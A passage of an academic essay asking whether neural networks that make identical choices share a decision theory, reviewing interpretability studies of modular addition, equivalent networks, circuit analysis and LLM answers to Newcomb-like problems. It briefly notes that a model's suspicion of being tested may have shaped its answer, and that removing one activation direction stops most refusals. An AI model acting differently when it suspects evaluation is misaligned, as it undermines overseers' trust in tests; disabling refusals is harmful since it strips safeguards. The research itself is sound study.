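FDT fits 100 of these choices, and EDT fits at most 92. Anthropic suggests that the apparent trend towards EDT may really be a trend towards FDT. This is plausible, but the evidence for FDT over EDT comes from twelve transcripts. Experts also didn't label what FDT recommends, so the count relies on the model's own opinion. The table would look the same if the model first settled on an answer and then attributed it to FDT.

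A closer look at an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, found less evidence of a preference for FDT. Cooper, who had checked the benchmark's answers, went through 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper judged that FDT and EDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain the model's answers to those questions. Ordinary EDT and FDT clearly recommend different answers on only three, one of which mentions EDT by name.

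One of the 13 questions resembled the smoking lesion. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, as standard EDT recommends in the original problem. Cooper counted this as a departure from EDT because EDT followers who use the tickle defence would smoke. So a score for agreement with EDT depends on which version of EDT the scorer uses.

Cooper had already set aside 16 other answers because the questions also tested something else. One question was whether an AI assistant must warn its user after noticing that her program will teach an agent to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who prefers EDT could easily agree that the assistant doesn't have to warn her.

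A difference in belief can be mistaken for a difference in theory in the same way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for making a model answer as a one-boxer, who trusts predictive systems, or as a two-boxer, who is sceptical of them and prefers guaranteed rewards. But a follower of EDT who thinks the predictor is no better than a coin toss will also take both boxes. If a model obeys the two-boxer instructions, we can't tell whether it has adopted a different theory or only trusts predictors less.

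Models with high agreement on a benchmark can also disagree completely about a single problem. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers to 150 questions from each of four benchmarks, including one on Newcomb-like problems. On that benchmark, every pair of models had a similarity score of at least 62%. But when the prompt described the other player in a prisoner's dilemma as 100% similar, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B always cooperated.

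The models' written reasoning suggests why. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as CDT does. Kundu and colleagues had another model search the transcripts for 17 kinds of justification. At high similarity, up to 96% of transcripts contained "superrationality", the idea that players who reason alike should pick whatever is best if they all pick it. This is good evidence against CDT as the source of those choices, if the written reasoning led to them. It doesn't distinguish EDT from FDT, because followers of either theory could reason this way about a twin.

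Anthropic published part of one transcript in which the model seemed to work like both Network A and Network B. The problem was Yudkowsky and Soares's XOR blackmail. An agent may be facing a scandal that would cost her $150 million. A perfect predictor sends her a letter demanding $100 million in either of two cases: there is a scandal and she won't pay, or there is no scandal and she will. EDT recommends paying, because once she has the letter, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

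FDT also recommends refusing, because it takes into account how an agent's willingness to pay affects when the letter arrives. Suppose the chance of a scandal is 1%. An agent who would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so she loses $100.5 million on average, including the cost of any scandal. An agent who would refuse gets the letter only if there is a scandal, and loses $1.5 million on average.

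Mythos 5 went through the three theories' reasoning and refused to pay. It also named the paper the problem came from, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares favour refusing, and wrote that this was the expected answer. Either the reasoning or the memory could have produced its choice, and Anthropic adds that a suspicion of being tested may have influenced the model. A tester could learn more by disguising the problem so the model didn't recognise it. But this wouldn't work on Network B, which has a stored choice for the disguised version too.

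## Trained networks that give the same answers by different computations

Networks A and B are imaginary, but researchers have trained real networks that give identical answers and compute them differently. They find such differences through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a network. A network can contain information without using it, so Barez, Wu and colleagues urge researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding it there (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The clearest results come from tasks so small that a tester can try every input.

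### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. The numbers run from 0 to 58 and then start again, so 40 + 30 = 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. Each network learned from a random 80% of them, and the researchers kept it only if it got all the others right. Unlike Network B and Block's conversation machine, these networks can't simply be tables of stored answers, because they solve sums they never saw in training.

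Many of the networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number *a* sits at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/59 and the whole number *k* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network calculates a score for each possible answer *c* and returns the answer with the highest score.

Some networks compute their scores with the Clock algorithm, which other researchers had already discovered. It works like telling the time. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1.

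1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Add their angles, which gives the point (cos *w*(*a* + *b*), sin *w*(*a* + *b*)). This requires multiplication, because cos *w*(*a* + *b*) equals cos *wa* × cos *wb* − sin *wa* × sin *wb*.
3. Score each answer *c* by how close it is to that point: **cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)**. The correct answer scores 1.

Others use what Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm:

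1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Find the midpoint of the straight line between them, which is usually inside the circle.
3. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance from the centre.
4. Score each answer *c* by comparing it with the result: **|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)**.

A 12-hour dial shows why this works. The midpoint of 6 and 8 lies in the direction of 7, and 7 doubled is 14, or 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1, on the opposite side of the dial, and 1 doubled is also 2. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 o'clock lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

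The network can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| roughly equals cos 2*t* and absolute values are easy to build from ReLU units.

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes it hard to get the right answer when two numbers are opposite each other. On the dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough that a little noise can push the midpoint into the wrong slice.

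Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six it got all of them right. A Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

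### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. These are the results for one typical network of each kind:

| Measure | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Gradient symmetry is high if slightly moving the first number's point changes a score in the same way as slightly moving the second's. A Pizza network first averages the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. A Clock network multiplies their coordinates, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is.

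Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among sums in which *a* and *b* are equally far apart, compared with all the sums together. A result near 0 means that the distance between the two numbers explains nearly all the variation, as the extra factor in the Pizza score predicts. On each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula also fit the network's scores better than the Clock formula did, accounting for over 99% of the variation compared with about 75%.

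Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each input counts. The Clock network had an ordinary attention mechanism and could use it to multiply, while the Pizza network's attention was fixed. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, though some seemed to use a mixture. Design alone does not determine which algorithm a network learns, since one very wide network with full attention learned Pizza after several attempts.

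Neither Clock nor Pizza was the usual outcome. Only 34% of the fully accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and deeper networks did so even less often. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail, so there may be many more ways to get all 3,481 sums right. However, other researchers have since argued that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm.

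### Choices and scores

The two formulas always favour the same answer, because the extra factor in the Pizza score is the same for every *c*. The scores can still be very different. Here are three sums that all equal 20, on a single circle with *k* = 1:

| Sum | Clock score for 20 | Pizza score for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 20 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 54 + 25 | 1 | 0.03 |

A Clock network and a Pizza network are therefore input-output equivalent if only the highest-scoring answer counts as the output, but not if all 59 scores do.

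Requiring two networks to rank the answers in the same order would be stricter than requiring the same top answer, but looser than requiring the same scores. On one circle, both formulas put all 59 answers in the same order. When a network adds up the scores from several circles, the order of the losing answers can change, because the extra factor differs between circles.

The same question arises for Networks A and B, whose scores could differ greatly even though their choices match. A decision theory specifies which action to choose, so it seems natural to treat the choice as the output and ignore the scores.

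But scores can affect behaviour when a language model picks its words at random, because the odds depend on the gaps between the scores. If two answers' scores differ by 5, standard random sampling picks the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the time. Multiplying both scores by 0.03, as the Pizza factor does for 54 + 25, shrinks the gap to 0.15, and sampling then picks that answer only 54% of the time.

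Two networks could thus agree on every problem when each returns its highest-scoring answer, but often disagree when each picks an answer at random. Someone who thinks that networks with identical choices share a decision theory has to specify how scores turn into choices before judging whether two networks choose alike.

### A pair that matches in its probabilities too

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) design two networks by hand. Both networks give any particular output with exactly the same probability, and each has only four units, which are either on or off.

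The first network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into each other. At each step, each of its four units should switch on if an odd number of the other three are on. The units follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second network is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel in only one direction. Its first unit switches on or off at random, and each later unit copies the one before it with 69.7% accuracy.

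An experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain. Without mistakes, both networks would return the input, which is obvious for the chain. In the recurrent network, the output depends on the states of the second, third and fourth units after the first step. Each of those three took input from the first unit, whose starting state survives because it counts three times, an odd number. The starting states of the other units count twice each and cancel out.

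To include the mistakes, we can convert each probability *p* of a correct step to 2*p* − 1 and multiply the results:

- Recurrent network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155
- Chain: 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155

Both networks therefore return the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%, whatever state the four units started in.

The two networks differ in integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much influence a system would lose over its own past and future states if it were cut apart in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits. The chain has none because its first unit receives no input from the other units, so cutting the connections into that unit changes nothing. The theory is controversial, but the example needs only a precise difference in mechanism, which integrated information provides even if it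 has nothing to do with consciousness.

An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later can't tell the two networks apart, however many trials they run. But the networks match only at that delay. Their output probabilities can differ by 48 percentage points after one step and by 7 after three. Networks A and B are a more extreme case because they agree under every behavioural test.

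Such pairs are at least easy to construct. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward twin that matches it at any delay we choose. The twin has a separate layer for each step, so a four-unit network run for two steps needs a twin with twelve units.

The experimenter can quickly tell the networks apart by recording their interior units. If she also records a single interior unit after the first step, she can expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, even if her sensor is wrong 10% of the time. If she records all four units, she needs about four trials. Recording only some of the units can still mislead her. In one recurrent network with one unit unrecorded, the same one-step recordings of the other three units are consistent with any amount of integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits. The maximum for any four-unit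 network is 1.21 bits.

### What it costs to establish a mechanism

He and colleagues also calculated how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. We start from the true mechanism and look for the nearest one that would make the claim false, where "near" means hard to distinguish with the measurements we can make. The information distance, written *D\**, is the average amount of evidence that one trial provides against that nearest rival if we choose our trials as well as possible. Let α be the chance we accept of asserting the claim when it is false. A method that is sure to establish the claim when it is true then needs, on average, at least

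log(1/α) / *D\**

trials, where log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose we claim that a coin lands heads more than half the time, and it actually does so 60% of the time. The nearest coin that would make the claim false is a fair one, and *D\** is about 0.020. If we accept a 5% chance of error, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so we need at least about 150 tosses. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, which is ten times closer to fair, *D\** falls to 0.0002 and the minimum rises a hundredfold, to about 15,000 tosses.

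If *D\** is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, someone who sees only Network A's choices can't establish that it constructs hypotheticals, because Network B doesn't construct them and would make exactly the same choices.

### Equal accuracy and unequal circuits

He and his colleagues then trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

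To find out which units carry the running result, the researchers copied values from one run of a network into another. Suppose the network reads 100 in one run and 110 in another, followed by 010 in both. The first run should end with "even" and the second with "odd". If copying some units' values from the second run into the first after the third digit makes the first run end with "odd", those units carried the result.

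They counted a set of units as sufficient if this worked more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They did the same with attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They tested ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 heads. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the training data. All ten ended up between 91% and 99% accurate:

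| Heads in the smallest sufficient set found | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

A run that is 91% accurate and one that is 99% accurate must give different answers on some sentences, so these language models are not input-output equivalent even on this one task, despite their similar accuracy. The recurrent networks match Networks A and B better because every one of them correctly handles all 64 possible sequences of six digits.

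The number of components is also a poor guide to the algorithm. Two networks could go through the same steps, with one storing the running result in two units and the other in three. The count also depends on a cutoff, so it can change when a head's success rate drops from 90.1% to 89.9%. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% over most of the training, while the smallest sufficient set found changed size twelve times.

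Some of the differences are too large for the cutoff to explain. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of sentences in one run and only 23.6% in another. This is good evidence that the two models organise the task differently, though they may still follow the same steps.

Such claims often need more thorough testing than researchers give them. In six other language models, He and colleagues found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38% of the time. Their method kept the error rate below the 5% they had allowed. They used it to establish 220 of 223 claims about how many heads are sufficient in seven larger models, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

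A separate test measured whether models refuse harmful requests, which is closer to a choice. In five models, it took 120 to 200 trials to show that removing a single direction from the model's internal activity stops most refusals. The models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. So testing a claim about how a model chooses need not take many trials, if someone can state the claim precisely enough.

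### Networks that make decisions

Adding numbers, telling whether a count is odd or even, and filling in a missing name all have correct answers that don't depend on what an agent wants. No published study seems to compare two trained networks that make the same choices between gambles, or against predictors, but use different decision procedures. A few studies come close in some respects.

*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) has the most exact match in choices. It proves that two learning models make the same decision after every possible history of actions and rewards. Both models choose repeatedly between options that give rewards with unknown probabilities. One keeps a full probability distribution, which amounts to counting wins and losses. The other keeps a single estimate and moves it a fraction of the way towards each new result, with the fraction shrinking each time.

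The two models can agree on the chance of winning at a single slot machine. Suppose the first model starts with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so its estimate is ½. After a real win, it has two wins and one loss, and its estimate rises to ⅔. The second model also starts at ½ and, after the win, moves a third of the way to 1, which brings it to ⅔. If the next play is a loss, the first model has two wins and two losses, so its estimate returns to ½. The second model moves a quarter of the way from ⅔ to 0, which also brings it back to ½.

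Researchers wrote these models down rather than training networks on a task. The models differ only in how they form beliefs. Both turn beliefs into choices by the same rule, so they share a decision theory even on the procedural view.

Neuroscientists have compared networks that make simple choices. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) taught rats to listen to a series of clicks that came from the left or the right and were high or low in pitch. Depending on a cue, the rat had to ignore pitch and turn towards the side with more clicks, or ignore location and turn right if most clicks were high and left if most were low.

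A network can do this by changing how the clicks enter its decision circuit, or by changing how the circuit responds to them. Pagan and colleagues engineered networks that used different mixtures of these mechanisms. All performed the task, and graphs of their choices against the strength of the evidence looked similar. Zhang, Feng and Min trained very simple networks that could change only the input, and designed slightly more complex ones by hand that changed only the response (*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, 2025).

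A finer measure of behaviour does separate some of Pagan and colleagues' networks. In some, the cue affects a click's influence immediately, while in others this takes time, so a click just before the choice counts about the same whether or not it is relevant. Networks of these two kinds could choose differently when the last few clicks are decisive. All the networks still follow the same rule of counting the relevant clicks and going with the majority. They carry it out by different means, but not in a way that would make one a follower of CDT and another a follower of EDT.

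*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three language models with 32 to 72 billion parameters always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when the prompt named the game. Inside each model it examined, a signal favouring cooperation surged and then partly faded, by amounts that varied between models.

Qwen-72B and Llama-70B no longer matched when they played 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording. Qwen-72B played close to an equilibrium (a set of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone) in 42% of the games, and Llama-70B in none. The models had responded to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the original prompt.

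Huang, Chen and colleagues found something similar with a gamble in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026). In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play.

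Most of the 28 language models that Huang and colleagues tested seemed to agree with people. At one setting, 26 of them named a finite price for the unlimited game, and the median was $10. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models named $21, its expected value. Someone who would pay only $10 for the unlimited game has no reason to pay more for a version without the largest prizes. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models don't share the human mechanism. They inferred this from the models' answers to the changed game, without examining their internal computations, so this is a case in which models and people behave differently.

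A small version of the missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could train networks on a few thousand versions of Newcomb's problem, with different prizes and predictors, and keep the ones that choose as FDT recommends in every version. One network might calculate the value of each action and compare them, as Network A does. Another might calculate the accuracy above which one-boxing pays more on average, which is ½ + 500/*M* for a prize of *M* dollars, and check whether the predictor exceeds it. The researchers could then copy the value of one-boxing from one problem into another, as He and colleagues did with the running count. That could change the first network's choice, but the second network has no such value to replace.

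## How the level of description decides whether two networks share an algorithm

Zhong and colleagues concluded that Clock and Pizza networks add modulo 59 by two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same one. McCracken and colleagues can accept that the details differ because they use the word "algorithm" at a less detailed level, for the strategy of the whole network. Earlier researchers used it for what a network does on a single circle.

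### One algorithm for Clock and Pizza

The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want 40 + 61 modulo 91, which is 10. Because 91 = 7 × 13, we can work with the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 instead. On division by 7, both numbers leave 5, and 5 + 5 = 10, which leaves 3, so the answer must be 3, 10, 17, 24 or another number in that series. On division by 13, the numbers leave 1 and 9, which add up to 10, so the answer must be 10, 23, 36 or another number in that series. The theorem guarantees that exactly one whole number below 91 is in both series, and here it is 10.

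This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but circles can do something similar. On a circle with *k* = 5, the number 12 sits right next to 0, because 5 × 12 = 60 is one more than a full turn. In the same way, 8 and 32 sit on either side of 20. If the right answer is 20, this circle gives 8 and 32 nearly the same score as 20. On a circle with *k* = 7, the neighbours of 20 are 3 and 37. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an approximate coset, and the network finds the answer by adding up the scores:

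| Possible answer | Score with *k* = 5 | Score with *k* = 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 32 | 0.99 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| 37 | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 45 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.71 |

The score for 45 is uncomfortably high, so more circles help. McCracken and colleagues prove that five circles with random spacings give at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. With a thousand times as many numbers to choose from, eleven circles would be enough.

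They call this strategy the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. One piece of evidence for it is that networks of every design they trained to add modulo 66 favoured circles that exactly match the factors of 66.

Whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail we keep:

| What counts as part of the algorithm | Are Clock and Pizza the same? |
|---|---|
| Every weight in the network | No |
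| How a circle combines the two numbers (multiplying or averaging) | No |
| Narrowing down the answer on several circles and adding the scores | Yes |
| The answer alone | Yes, and a table of all 3,481 sums is the same too |

The description in the third row still excludes some networks, such as one that stored every sum or one that added in the ordinary way and subtracted 59 when necessary. But even at this level, people could disagree about which networks share an algorithm. Some simple networks that don't learn their own way of representing the numbers use all 29 possible spacings instead of a handful. They have the same algorithm as the others only if using few spacings isn't part of that algorithm.

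Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and dispute the second row. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the signals entering the first layer of units after attention. In both networks, the pairs of numbers filled a disc, as expected if the networks average the two points. Adding angles, as the Clock algorithm does, would have placed each pair on the edge of a circle. The units in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a mark of Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

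McCracken and colleagues ignore a difference, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues deny that it exists. The second argument doesn't fully explain why Zhong and colleagues measured such different gradient symmetry in the two kinds of network. Two networks can have the same disc at one layer and still differ elsewhere.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different geometry in a third design, which places the two numbers' points side by side instead of adding them. Its pairs formed the surface of a doughnut, unlike those in Clock and Pizza, but the design still fits the strategy of narrowing down the answer on several circles.

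### Comparing algorithms without describing them

The researchers on both sides of this dispute first described an algorithm and then looked for it in a network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without saying what that way is. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its answers on the task. The variants should still work in the same way as the original.
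2. Record the internal activity of the models and their variants on the same inputs.
3. Check whether a linear formula converts the first model's activity more accurately into that of its own variant or that of the second model. Do the same for the second model.
4. Repeat with new variants.

If the two models work in the same way, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants, so its own variant should win about half of the comparisons. Sun and Toneva's congruity score is 1 if a model's own variant wins exactly half the time and 0 if it always wins. If the variant wins 120 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.8.

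Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task for which they knew the right verdict. Given ten numbers from 1 to 10, a network has to determine whether each number appears exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, since a repeated number would put two odds or two evens next to each other. The other two look for repeats without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats among the counts. With three numbers, 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which passes, and 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, which fails.

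Sun and Toneva turned each solution into 100 networks of different shapes and sizes, all at least 96% accurate. Networks built from the same solution had high scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting solutions and the other two. These scores are consistent with counting six algorithms under a strict standard or two under a loose one.

They then tested language models on completing a sentence with the right name, the task He and colleagues used to compare ten runs of Pythia-160m. Other researchers had already looked inside GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that the two families do this differently. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia models of very different sizes seemed to work in the same way, even though He and colleagues found that runs of a single size can need different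 numbers of attention heads.

The tester still has to choose a level of description, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this level depends entirely on which changes she allows in the first step of the procedure. If she also let a variant replace sorting with counting, she would have to treat all six solutions as one algorithm.

We have to choose a level of description before we can usefully say whether two models share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove that if a match at any level were enough, any two models that give the same outputs on a task would share an algorithm. This is because we can describe any model as a single step from input to output, and two models with the same outputs have the same one-step description.

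They also prove that a third model could run both of the others side by side and average their answers, and each of the two would then be a correct description of it, however different they are. They further prove that requiring a one-to-one match between the two models' states doesn't help. If each model has a spare part that doesn't affect its output, the spare part of one can encode the whole state of the other, since a single real number can encode any list of real numbers. This is much like Chalmers's machine with a dial and a record of its inputs.

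Networks A and B share an algorithm in this empty sense. If we instead required a match at every level, A would not share an algorithm even with a copy of itself that stored the same values in a different place.

### Many descriptions of one network

Even at a chosen level of description, more than one algorithm may fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on the logical function XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and return 1 if either holds.

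Méloux and colleagues tested every part of the network that might do the task on its own. They found 85 that did it perfectly, and each fit an average of 535.8 different interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 matches in total. Méloux and colleagues didn't count descriptions that only swapped 0 and 1, so these multiple interpretations are a separate problem from the gate that computes either AND or OR.

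When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when a network had to compute several functions at once. This makes sense because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from noise), and many descriptions fit so little behaviour. The problem also occurs beyond XOR. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 sufficient circuits in its last few layers alone.

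Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs. For that purpose, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something like the reverse, with different-looking circuits doing the same thing. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. If a model saw A B C D and later A B C, it should produce D. The researchers varied how common the copied words and word fragments were in the models' training data. An automated method then removed the connections that had little effect, leaving a circuit. This produced 75 circuits.

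The circuits for rare items were larger than those for common items and had different connections. Yet a circuit found with rare items also worked on common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between groups gave no sign that the model was computing something different for each. Even repeated searches with items of the same frequency found different circuits, so some of the differences came from the search itself.

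Bayat Makou and colleagues' result also depended on the level at which they tested a circuit. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, not just the connections that the search selected. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the pattern they had found.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy an item from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. The researchers found different circuits for the two rules, and this time the circuits did different things. This is a little like the contrast between Networks A and B, except that the two rules also led to different answers. The researchers didn't look for differences within a component, and their test could miss accuracy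 differences of about one or two percentage points.

A researcher who finds that two networks use different circuits to choose between one box and two in Newcomb's problem hasn't yet shown that the networks follow different rules. She also has to check whether the circuits can replace each other.

### Why one standard won't serve every purpose

*When are two algorithms the same?*, by Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, gives reasons to doubt that any single standard could settle such disputes. One example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, we can divide repeatedly and keep the remainders. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Or we can keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. The pair 48 and 18 becomes 30 and 18, then 12 and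 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6.

Most mathematicians call both the subtraction method and the division method Euclid's algorithm, although Euclid described subtraction. But a child who can subtract but not divide can use only the first. On a very simple computer that writes 6 as six strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two methods become the same program. The choice of programming language can therefore decide whether two methods count as the same algorithm.

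The right standard also depends on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. Someone programming a phone may care a lot about how much memory a method needs, while someone programming a large computer can ignore it. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from numbers to polynomials cares about the idea behind it, not its speed.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that there is a problem even for one person with one purpose. Suppose 63 yes-or-no questions are arranged in a tree, so that each answer determines the next question. One program asks six questions, following a single path down the tree. Another reads all 63 answers at once and looks up the result in a table with a row for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations. A chain of other programs connects these two. Each reads the first *k* answers, uses a table for those, and then continues one question at a time. Going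 from *k* to *k* + 1 looks too small a change to make a different algorithm, but the programs at the two ends look like different algorithms. Both impressions can't be right if "the same algorithm" is an equivalence relation, because if each program is the same as the next, the first must be the same as the last.

A similar chain connects Networks A and B. Suppose a network has stored its choices for *k* decision problems and constructs hypotheticals for all the others. It is A when *k* is zero and B when *k* covers every problem. Storing one more choice hardly seems enough to change which decision theory a network has, since people who have thought about Newcomb's problem also remember their answer.

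This suggests that a sharp line between A and B would be arbitrary, and that a network could follow a procedure to some degree. I don't think it shows that A and B have the same decision theory, just as losing hairs one at a time doesn't show that bald men have hair.

Doubrovinski's distance between programs allows for degrees of similarity, but the distance between the two ends of a chain of programs is never more than its longest single step. Because one simple rule can turn each program in the tree example into the next, the tree and the table count as close together. This makes the standard consistent, but it ignores a difference that most people would notice. Doubrovinski also proved that, for any function with infinitely many inputs, no general method can estimate the distance even roughly, including one that could always find out whether a program finishes.

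### A level for decision theories

The right standard for saying that two networks share an algorithm may depend on why someone wants to know which decision theory a network has. Someone who only bets on a network's choices needs to know only those choices. Predicting what the network would do if its beliefs about what causes what changed requires knowing more than its choices, but not every weight.

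Yudkowsky and Soares remark that CDT, EDT and FDT differ only in how they represent the world and construct hypotheticals. This suggests a level of description. Two systems have the same decision theory if they represent the world in the same form and use the same rule to construct a hypothetical for each action. At this level, we ignore the order in which a system evaluates its actions, where it stores the results and how it does its arithmetic. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, we would record the following:

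| Theory | What the agent represents | What changes when she imagines defecting |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Probabilities | Whatever her defecting is evidence about |
| CDT | Probabilities and causes | Whatever her defecting causes |
| FDT | Probabilities, causes and logical dependence | Whatever depends on her decision function's output |

This level has clear advantages. EDT with the tickle defence and CDT are different theories whichever agents they cover, because one uses evidence and the other uses causes. The two slot-machine models share a theory because they differ only in how they form beliefs.

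A tester would have to look at both the representation and the hypotheticals. Consider three agents who all take one box in Newcomb's problem. One follows EDT, another follows FDT, and the third is the confused follower of CDT who thinks that leaving the $1,000 behind makes the million appear. All three imagine that box B is probably full if they take one box and probably empty if they take both, so their hypotheticals match. To tell the agents apart, the tester has to find out why each one expects the contents of the box to vary with its choice. If she removed the false belief about causes, only the third agent would switch to taking both boxes.

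Network A constructs hypotheticals and Network B doesn't, so they don't have the same decision theory, even if someone filled B's table with A's own answers. In that case, FDT still advises A to cooperate with B. The level of description suited to ascribing a decision theory doesn't have to be the one that determines what depends on what.

A behaviourist could reply that we can group B's internal states and call the groups hypotheticals, as Clarke's argument suggests. To rule this out, we can require a hypothetical to have parts that an experimenter can change separately. If she changes the box from full to empty in A's picture of one-boxing, the value A gives to one-boxing should fall by $1,000,000. She can't make the same change in B, because B has no picture of the box.

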